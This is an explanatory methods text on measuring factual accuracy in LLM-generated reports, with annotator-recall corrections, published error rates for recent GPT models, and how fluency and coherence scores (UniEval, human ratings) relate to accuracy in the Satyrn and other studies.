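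For small fractions, the Wilson interval works better than the formula above. GPT-4's refuted fraction of 1.1 percent, for example, corresponds to about four claims in 400. The formula would give an interval from almost zero to 2 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. Correlation between claims would widen the Wilson interval.

When the systems write about the same subjects, the evaluator can also compare their scores subject by subject, which cancels out differences in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 30 news articles. The top system had a supportive score of 0.230, significantly better than the fifth system's 0.173, but the top four, with scores down to 0.201, were too close to rank.

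### Correcting for errors that annotators miss

Intervals don't account for missed errors, which inflate the score however many reports the evaluator adds. If hidden test claims have given an estimate of the annotators' precision and recall, a simple correction is:

true error rate = observed error rate × precision ÷ recall

Suppose annotators label 14 percent of claims refuted or confabulated, with 90 percent precision and 70 percent recall. The corrected error rate is 14 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 18 percent, so the accuracy estimate falls from 86 to 82 percent.

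The correction depends on how accurate the estimate of recall is. If the 70 percent comes from finding 14 of 20 planted errors, the interval for recall runs from about 48 to 86 percent, and the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 15 to 26 percent. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, which would make recall look too high and the correction too small.

Annotators' recall can also differ between systems. Suppose system A makes errors in 10 percent of its claims, mostly wrong numbers, and annotators find 90 percent of them. System B makes errors in 14 percent of its claims, mostly subtle misinterpretations, and annotators find half of them. The observed error rates are 9 percent for A and 7 percent for B, so B looks better even though it is less accurate. Applying the same correction to both wouldn't fix the order. The evaluator would need a separate recall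 estimate for each type of error, and therefore many more hidden claims.

Some studies correct their error rates only for the checker's precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) measures refuted claims in the reasoning of coding agents. A manual check confirmed 86.3 percent of a sample of flagged errors, which reduced the estimated error rate to 9.6 percent. The researchers didn't look for missed errors, so they call this a lower bound. If the checker had found only 70 percent of the errors, the true rate would be nearly 14 percent.

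The same study shows why an overall error rate can be hard to interpret. Qwen3.8 had a higher rate than the older Qwen3.6, 12.0 percent against 9.8, mostly because it made a different mix of claim types. If it had been wrong on each type as often as Qwen3.6 was, its rate would still have been 11.7 percent. Comparing the systems within each type of claim would reveal this.

### Error rates for newer models

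Published error rates for newer models come from different tasks, and many count something other than claims. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates by claim and by response for GPT-5 and earlier models. For GPT-5's thinking version, 4.5 percent of claims were incorrect, and 4.8 percent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7 and 22.0 percent.

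OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 uses the same two measures on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access looked for errors. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8 percent of its responses had a major error. The site gives 1.1 and 7.3 percent for GPT-5 Thinking.

Between the two sets of figures, GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell by three-quarters, while its rate of responses with a major error rose by half. Different prompts, a different grader or a newer version of the model could explain this. Splitting responses into more and smaller claims would also lower the claim error rate without lowering the response error rate. Comparing GPT-5's 4.5 percent with GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent is therefore not a fair way to measure progress.

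Error rates per claim and per response can diverge even within one test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. For example, if a model makes ten independent claims per response with a 10 percent error rate, about 65 percent of its responses will contain an error. If the error rate falls to 7.7 percent but the number of claims rises to 13, that share barely changes.

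The prompts were also unusually hard, because they came from conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The later cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use the same kind of conversations, but measure only how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the one the user reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

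The card for the faster GPT-5.5 Instant is a better example of how to report results. OpenAI states there what evidence the grader used, gives error rates for both claims and responses, and separates three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, reported failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A rate with an unclear denominator can be misleading. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had 57 percent accuracy and an 86 percent "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they must have different denominators. If the 86 percent covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, then the model answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6 percent.

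Studies of research agents involve tasks closer to report writing. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with Cochrane systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes to the components of research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a benchmark with 100 tasks drawn from the use of search company Perplexity's products.

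| Source | Evidence | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearchEval* | A checking agent's findings | Statements in reports | 59 to 77% right, 5 to 15% wrong |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | Cochrane reviews | Facts in conclusions by o3-deep-research | 60.9% supported |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | Cochrane reviews | Whole conclusions by three research agents | 55 to 75% had at least one contradicted fact |
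| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Documents retrieved for a query | One system's multi-document summaries | 62.0% had mistakes |
| DRACO | Task-specific criteria, some with penalties | Accuracy criteria | 68% for the best system |
| *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* | Material from the coding task | Units of agents' reasoning | At least 9.6% refuted |

These results don't show that research agents get a third of their facts wrong. A fact that a Cochrane review doesn't mention may still be true, and the 62 percent figure is for intermediate summaries inside one system, not its final reports. In *DeepResearchEval*, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for every system listed, which means that much of the gap between 77 and 100 percent consists of statements the checker could neither confirm nor refute. Many of the systems in these studies also date from 2025.

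None of these rates can substitute for measuring how accurately a current model writes from a short fact list. That task requires no searching, so a wrong number is hard to excuse. An evaluator can measure this accuracy directly by giving a current model the published Satyrn prompts and labelling its reports with the same rubric, which would keep the evidence and the denominator the same as in the 2024 results.

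## Fluency and coherence scores beside factual accuracy

An accurate report can still be hard to read, so many evaluations also score fluency (how natural and grammatical the sentences are) and coherence (how well they fit together). A text can do well on one and badly on the other. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a three-sentence news summary about the footballer Harry Kane. The summary mentions his award nominations, his "release" from the awards ceremony and his appearance in an animation, without connecting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts gave it 1 for fluency and 0 for coherence.

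Fluency and coherence scores matter to an evaluation of accuracy because a system might become more accurate by writing worse prose, and annotators might overlook errors when the prose is good.

### How people rate fluency

*Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) tested DataTuner, a system that turns structured data into text. Crowd workers rated 150 examples from each of four datasets on a seven-point scale. The instructions defined high fluency as "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". Workers saw different systems' texts for the same data together, because earlier research had found this makes ratings more consistent.

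The ratings also reflect the raters' tastes. DataTuner's restaurant descriptions averaged 5.46 for fluency, compared with 4.42 for those written by people. Some of the low-rated human texts were informal, such as "It serves Chinese food for less." The researchers suggest that raters preferred more common wording, so a higher fluency rating doesn't always mean better writing.

### How UniEval calculates its scores

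UniEval, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, is a language model that answers yes/no questions about a text. For fluency, the question is "Is this a fluent paragraph?" For coherence, it is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the model also receives the source document. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. UniEval scores coherence once for the whole text, but it scores fluency for each sentence and takes the average. Averaging can hide a bad sentence. If 15 sentences score 0.95 and one garbled sentence scores 0.05, the average is still 0.89.

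Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval on examples that a program had labelled good or bad, without using human ratings. The good examples were reference summaries of news articles. The program made summaries less fluent by repeating, deleting or shuffling a short run of words, and less coherent by replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary. UniEval therefore learned to recognise scrambled phrases and misplaced sentences, but this training did little to teach it to mark down well-formed sentences that are wordy or uninformative.

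On a standard set of summaries, UniEval's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.575 for coherence and 0.449 for fluency, where 1 would mean it ranked the summaries in the same order as people did. Its correlation with ratings of naturalness was only 0.33 on short texts about restaurants and 0.32 on short texts about hotels, which are closer to the Satyrn reports because systems wrote them from data.

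### The scores in the Satyrn study

Sterbentz and colleagues used UniEval for both scores, with each report's fact list as the source document for coherence.

| What the model received | Model | Factual | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-4 | 47.7% | 0.928 | 0.971 |
| Data files (Code Interpreter) | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 0.887 | 0.946 |
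| Satyrn's results as tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 62.8% | 0.890 | 0.970 |
| Satyrn's results as tables | GPT-4 | 83.2% | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86.3% | 0.878 | 0.929 |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86.3% | 0.946 | 0.977 |

The table shows no sign that the more accurate systems write less fluent or coherent reports. The factual share varies by 41 points, while fluency stays between 0.878 and 0.946 and coherence between 0.919 and 0.980. The correlation with the factual share is about 0.08 for fluency and 0.29 for coherence.

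Eight rows are too few to estimate these correlations reliably. The 95 percent interval for the fluency correlation runs from about −0.66 to 0.74, and leaving out the row for GPT-4 without data raises the correlation from 0.08 to 0.30.

Fluency depends mostly on which model wrote the report, so it is more useful to compare each model with itself. All four GPT-4 rows have fluency scores of at least 0.904, while the four rows for smaller models have scores of at most 0.890. Within the same model, fluency and coherence did not consistently fall when accuracy rose. When Mistral-7B received sentences instead of tables, its accuracy rose by 34 points, its fluency stayed at 0.887 and its coherence rose by 0.034. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy rose by 23.5 points, while its fluency fell by 0.012 and its coherence by 0.041.

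### No trade-off, or an insensitive measure?

GPT-4 without data scored 0.928 for fluency and 0.971 for coherence, which is surprising given how many placeholders its reports contained. Its Lake County report, for example, includes "X%", "(greater/lesser)" and "(insert conclusion based on the data provided)". The published scores are averages over all the system's reports, so the Lake County report may have scored lower.

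UniEval might overlook this problem because of how it was trained. Replacing a number with a letter leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the text doesn't resemble the scrambled phrases that UniEval learned to score low. The report also stays on the same subject as the fact list, so it doesn't resemble a summary with a sentence from another article. People may penalize the problem more. Crowd workers gave low fluency ratings to sentences such as "PATIENT-1 is made with PATIENT-1 and PATIENT-2," which were among the texts that Harkous and colleagues collected from an older system.

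The Satyrn reports also differ from the summaries UniEval was trained on. A summary is normally much shorter than its source, but the Oregon report is more than twice as long as its fact list. UniEval's scores may still be sensible, but Sterbentz and colleagues don't compare them with human ratings.

The scores are reasonable evidence that none of the systems usually wrote garbled or off-topic text. They are not sensitive enough to show that Satyrn achieved its accuracy without making its reports worse to read, for example by making them repetitive or stilted.

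An evaluator can check an automatic scorer by testing it on damaged copies of a few reports. One copy could have its paragraphs in random order, another could have letters instead of figures, and a third could include a paragraph about a different state. If shuffling the paragraphs barely changes the coherence score, the score is a poor measure of how well a system organises its reports.

### Studies that found a cost

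*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes models that summarise hospital stays. The models were trained on existing summaries, many of which include details missing from the available notes, which can teach a model to invent details. The researchers tried removing the poorly supported examples and, separately, rewriting the unsupported sentences. A clinician then rated each model's summaries of ten hospital stays from 1 to 5. The consistency rating measures agreement with the notes.

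| Training examples | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Poorly supported ones removed | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Removing examples more than doubled consistency but lowered fluency. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller training set, and one summary from the model trained on it had a misspelling and a missing word. Rewriting sentences avoided this loss but lowered coherence, possibly because the method rewrote each sentence without regard to its place in the summary.

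With only ten summaries from each model, the drops could be due to chance. Coherence ratings had a standard deviation of 1.34 within each system. If the ratings are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is 1.96 × 1.34 × √(2 ÷ 10), or about 1.2 points, which is more than the 0.8-point drop. The same calculation for consistency gives a margin of 0.9 points, so the gains of 1.7 and 2.0 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

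The possible losses in fluency and coherence seem to come from the method used rather than from accuracy itself. A larger set of well-supported examples might have preserved fluency, and rewriting whole summaries might have preserved coherence.

Other methods may reduce the useful content in a text. In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) had a language model plan each sentence of an answer before writing it. The plan lists the source sentences to use and whether to copy, paraphrase, shorten or combine them. Every sentence in the answer then cites its sources.

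This method produced better citations in all three tests than a model that wrote its answer and citations together. The citation score is an F1 from 0 to 100 that combines the share of statements the citations support with the share of citations that are correct. The content score measures exact match with known answers for the short factual questions and word overlap with a reference text for the other two tasks.

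| Task | Citation score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 62.7 to 87.1 | 44.0 to 41.0 |
| Questions needing long answers | 55.4 to 94.4 | 39.4 to 32.3 |
| Summaries of several documents | 63.8 to 94.4 | 19.5 to 19.3 |

The loss of content is clearest for the long answers. Some of this loss may come from the measure, because word overlap penalises correct answers that use different words. Wan and colleagues report a smaller decrease when people or stronger language models judged whether the answers were correct.

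Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, gives an example of a conflict between accuracy and relevance. An annotator compared abstracts from three models, one tuned for relevance, one tuned for faithfulness to the source, and one with neither kind of tuning. The annotator rated the relevance-tuned model's abstract the most relevant and the faithfulness-tuned model's abstract the least relevant. One example shows only that the conflict can happen. Adams also found that sentences became less faithful as summaries grew longer, so a model could raise its accuracy by writing shorter summaries.

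A fluency score wouldn't detect these losses of content, because a short report that leaves out half the facts can still be fluent. An evaluator who suspects that a system has become more accurate by writing less should also check coverage.

### When errors lower fluency ratings

A rater's opinion of one quality can affect their rating of another, even when an evaluator asks for separate ratings. In one of Harkous and colleagues' datasets, crowd workers rated an older system 4.54 for fluency and DataTuner 5.23. They judged 44 percent of the older system's texts accurate, compared with 84 percent of DataTuner's. The researchers suspect that errors in meaning explain part of the fluency gap. One text gave an airport "a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but makes no sense because Sharif is a Pakistani politician.

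However, three versions of DataTuner had accuracy between 72 and 84 percent on the same dataset, while their fluency ratings ranged only from 5.20 to 5.27. An error probably affects fluency ratings most when it is absurd enough for a rater to notice without seeing the data. A report that gives Oregon's median wildfire size as 820 acres instead of 280 would seem just as fluent.

Zhong and colleagues' results also suggest some overlap between fluency and agreement with the source. They trained one version of UniEval only to detect disagreement with the source, and its scores still correlated at 0.366 with human fluency ratings, compared with 0.433 for the version trained only on fluency. Raters may have confused the two qualities, or systems that wrote badly may also have made more factual errors.

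### When confident writing hides errors

The opposite effect is more serious for an accuracy evaluation. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

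| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowd workers found fewer. Even if every error the workers reported was real, they would have caught a little over half of the errors in cautious answers and about a tenth of those in assertive answers. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles. They also acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

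Length may explain part of the difference in real errors, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong. But it doesn't explain why the workers missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers' general impression of an answer influences their other ratings.

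Annotators who check each claim against a short fact list should be less influenced by a report's style, because they don't have to decide whether a claim sounds right. The evaluator can measure any remaining effect with hidden test claims. For example, some reports could state the wrong figure of 820 acres plainly, and others could introduce it with "The data clearly show". If annotators miss the error more often in the confident version, style is affecting the accuracy scores.

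### Is confabulated text more coherent?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that invented content can make a text more coherent, because people also use stories to make sense of incomplete information. They use "confabulation" for hallucinated content in general, including claims that a Satyrn annotator would label refuted. They measured "narrativity", the probability that a text is a story according to a classifier trained on Reddit posts. In three sets of dialogue, hallucinated replies had higher average narrativity than truthful ones.

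The evidence for language models is weaker than this suggests. People wrote the replies in the dataset with the largest difference (0.620 against 0.518). In the dataset of hallucinated ChatGPT replies, the difference was only 0.017 (0.655 against 0.638).

The link to coherence is also indirect. Sui and colleagues found that replies with higher narrativity tended to score higher on an automatic measure of coherence, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation (pseudo R² = 0.004). This result is therefore no reason to expect that removing confabulated claims will make a report noticeably less coherent.

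### Which label changes with style

Writing style probably affects the number of confabulated claims more than the number of refuted ones. To connect two facts, a writer often adds a cause, a judgment or a broader meaning that the fact list can't confirm or contradict. Conclusions often contain such claims too, or advice.

The sample reports written from Satyrn's sentences show this pattern. The table labels the claims in four closing paragraphs by the rules from earlier sections.

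| Report | Factual | Refuted | Confabulated | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 2 | 0 | 2 | Advice on fire prevention |
| Los Angeles | 3 | 1 | 0 | Rents in the "middle range" |
| Judge Kim | 2 | 0 | 1 | "Room for growth" |
| Lake County (GPT-4) | 3 | 0 | 3 | "Improving quality of life" |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 6 | |

Confabulated claims make up 35 percent of the total, compared with an average of 12.6 percent in the reports GPT-4 wrote from Satyrn's sentences. Four paragraphs are a very small sample, and the labels here may be stricter than the study's, so the true difference could be much smaller.

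An interpretation can also be refuted if the fact list contains enough information to test it, as in the Los Angeles example. This is most likely for comparisons, such as Mistral-7B's mistake about Lake County's initial poverty rate.

The eight rows of the Satyrn table fit this explanation only loosely. Fluency correlates with the confabulated share at 0.33 and with the refuted share at −0.37. But the first correlation falls to 0.18 without the GPT-4 reports that had no data, so it is weak evidence that more fluent systems confabulate more.

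A more direct test is to delete the confabulated claims from a set of reports, repair the grammar where necessary, and ask new raters to score both versions without telling them which is which. If the shorter versions score just as high on coherence, the system could leave those claims out without making its reports worse for the reader.

### Collecting the ratings

The people who label the claims should not also rate the writing. Hosking and colleagues prevented workers from doing more than one type of annotation. They also compared overall quality scores from people who had and hadn't checked for a list of specific errors. The checkers' scores were more closely related to those errors, which suggests that checking had influenced their overall opinion.

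Looking for errors may also change how accurate a system seems. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people gave feedback on a system that detects faces in images. The system's accuracy stayed constant, but participants thought it got worse. Those who gave interactive feedback perceived a larger decline than those who gave only binary feedback. The task was very different from reading reports, but annotators might also judge prose more harshly after an hour of correcting claims.

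A project with only two people can split the reports into halves. One person labels the claims in the first half and rates the writing in the second, and the other does the reverse, so nobody does both tasks on the same report. But each report then has only one set of labels, so both people also need to label an extra sample to measure agreement.

If the same person rates the writing and labels the facts in a report, it is probably better to rate the writing first, before seeing the fact list. A good first impression could still influence the labels, but the annotator can check those against the evidence. There is no similar way to check whether knowing that half the figures are wrong has influenced a fluency rating.

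The instructions should also keep the rating tasks separate. Harkous and colleagues told the workers who judged accuracy to ignore grammar and style. Fluency raters should be told to ignore whether the statements are true. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to rate placeholders and unfinished sentences, so that two raters don't give very different scores to a report full of "X%".

### Reporting the scores side by side

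Averaging accuracy, fluency and coherence into one number can hide low accuracy. In the Satyrn study, GPT-4 without data would score (0.477 + 0.928 + 0.971) ÷ 3, or 0.79, although more than half of its claims were refuted or confabulated. Code Interpreter's accuracy was nine points higher, but its average would be only slightly higher, at 0.80.

The average can also change which system ranks first. Among the models that wrote from Satyrn's sentences, Mistral-7B had the highest accuracy, but GPT-4 would have the highest average (0.93 against 0.92) because its prose was more fluent. Some readers might prefer GPT-4's reports for their fluency, but they should be able to see that those reports are less accurate.

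The evaluator can instead set a minimum standard for fluency and coherence, and compare the systems that meet it on accuracy and coverage. The results table should still give every score separately, along with the three claim percentages. It should also include each system's lowest fluency and coherence scores, because a system can average 0.95 and still produce a few unusable reports.
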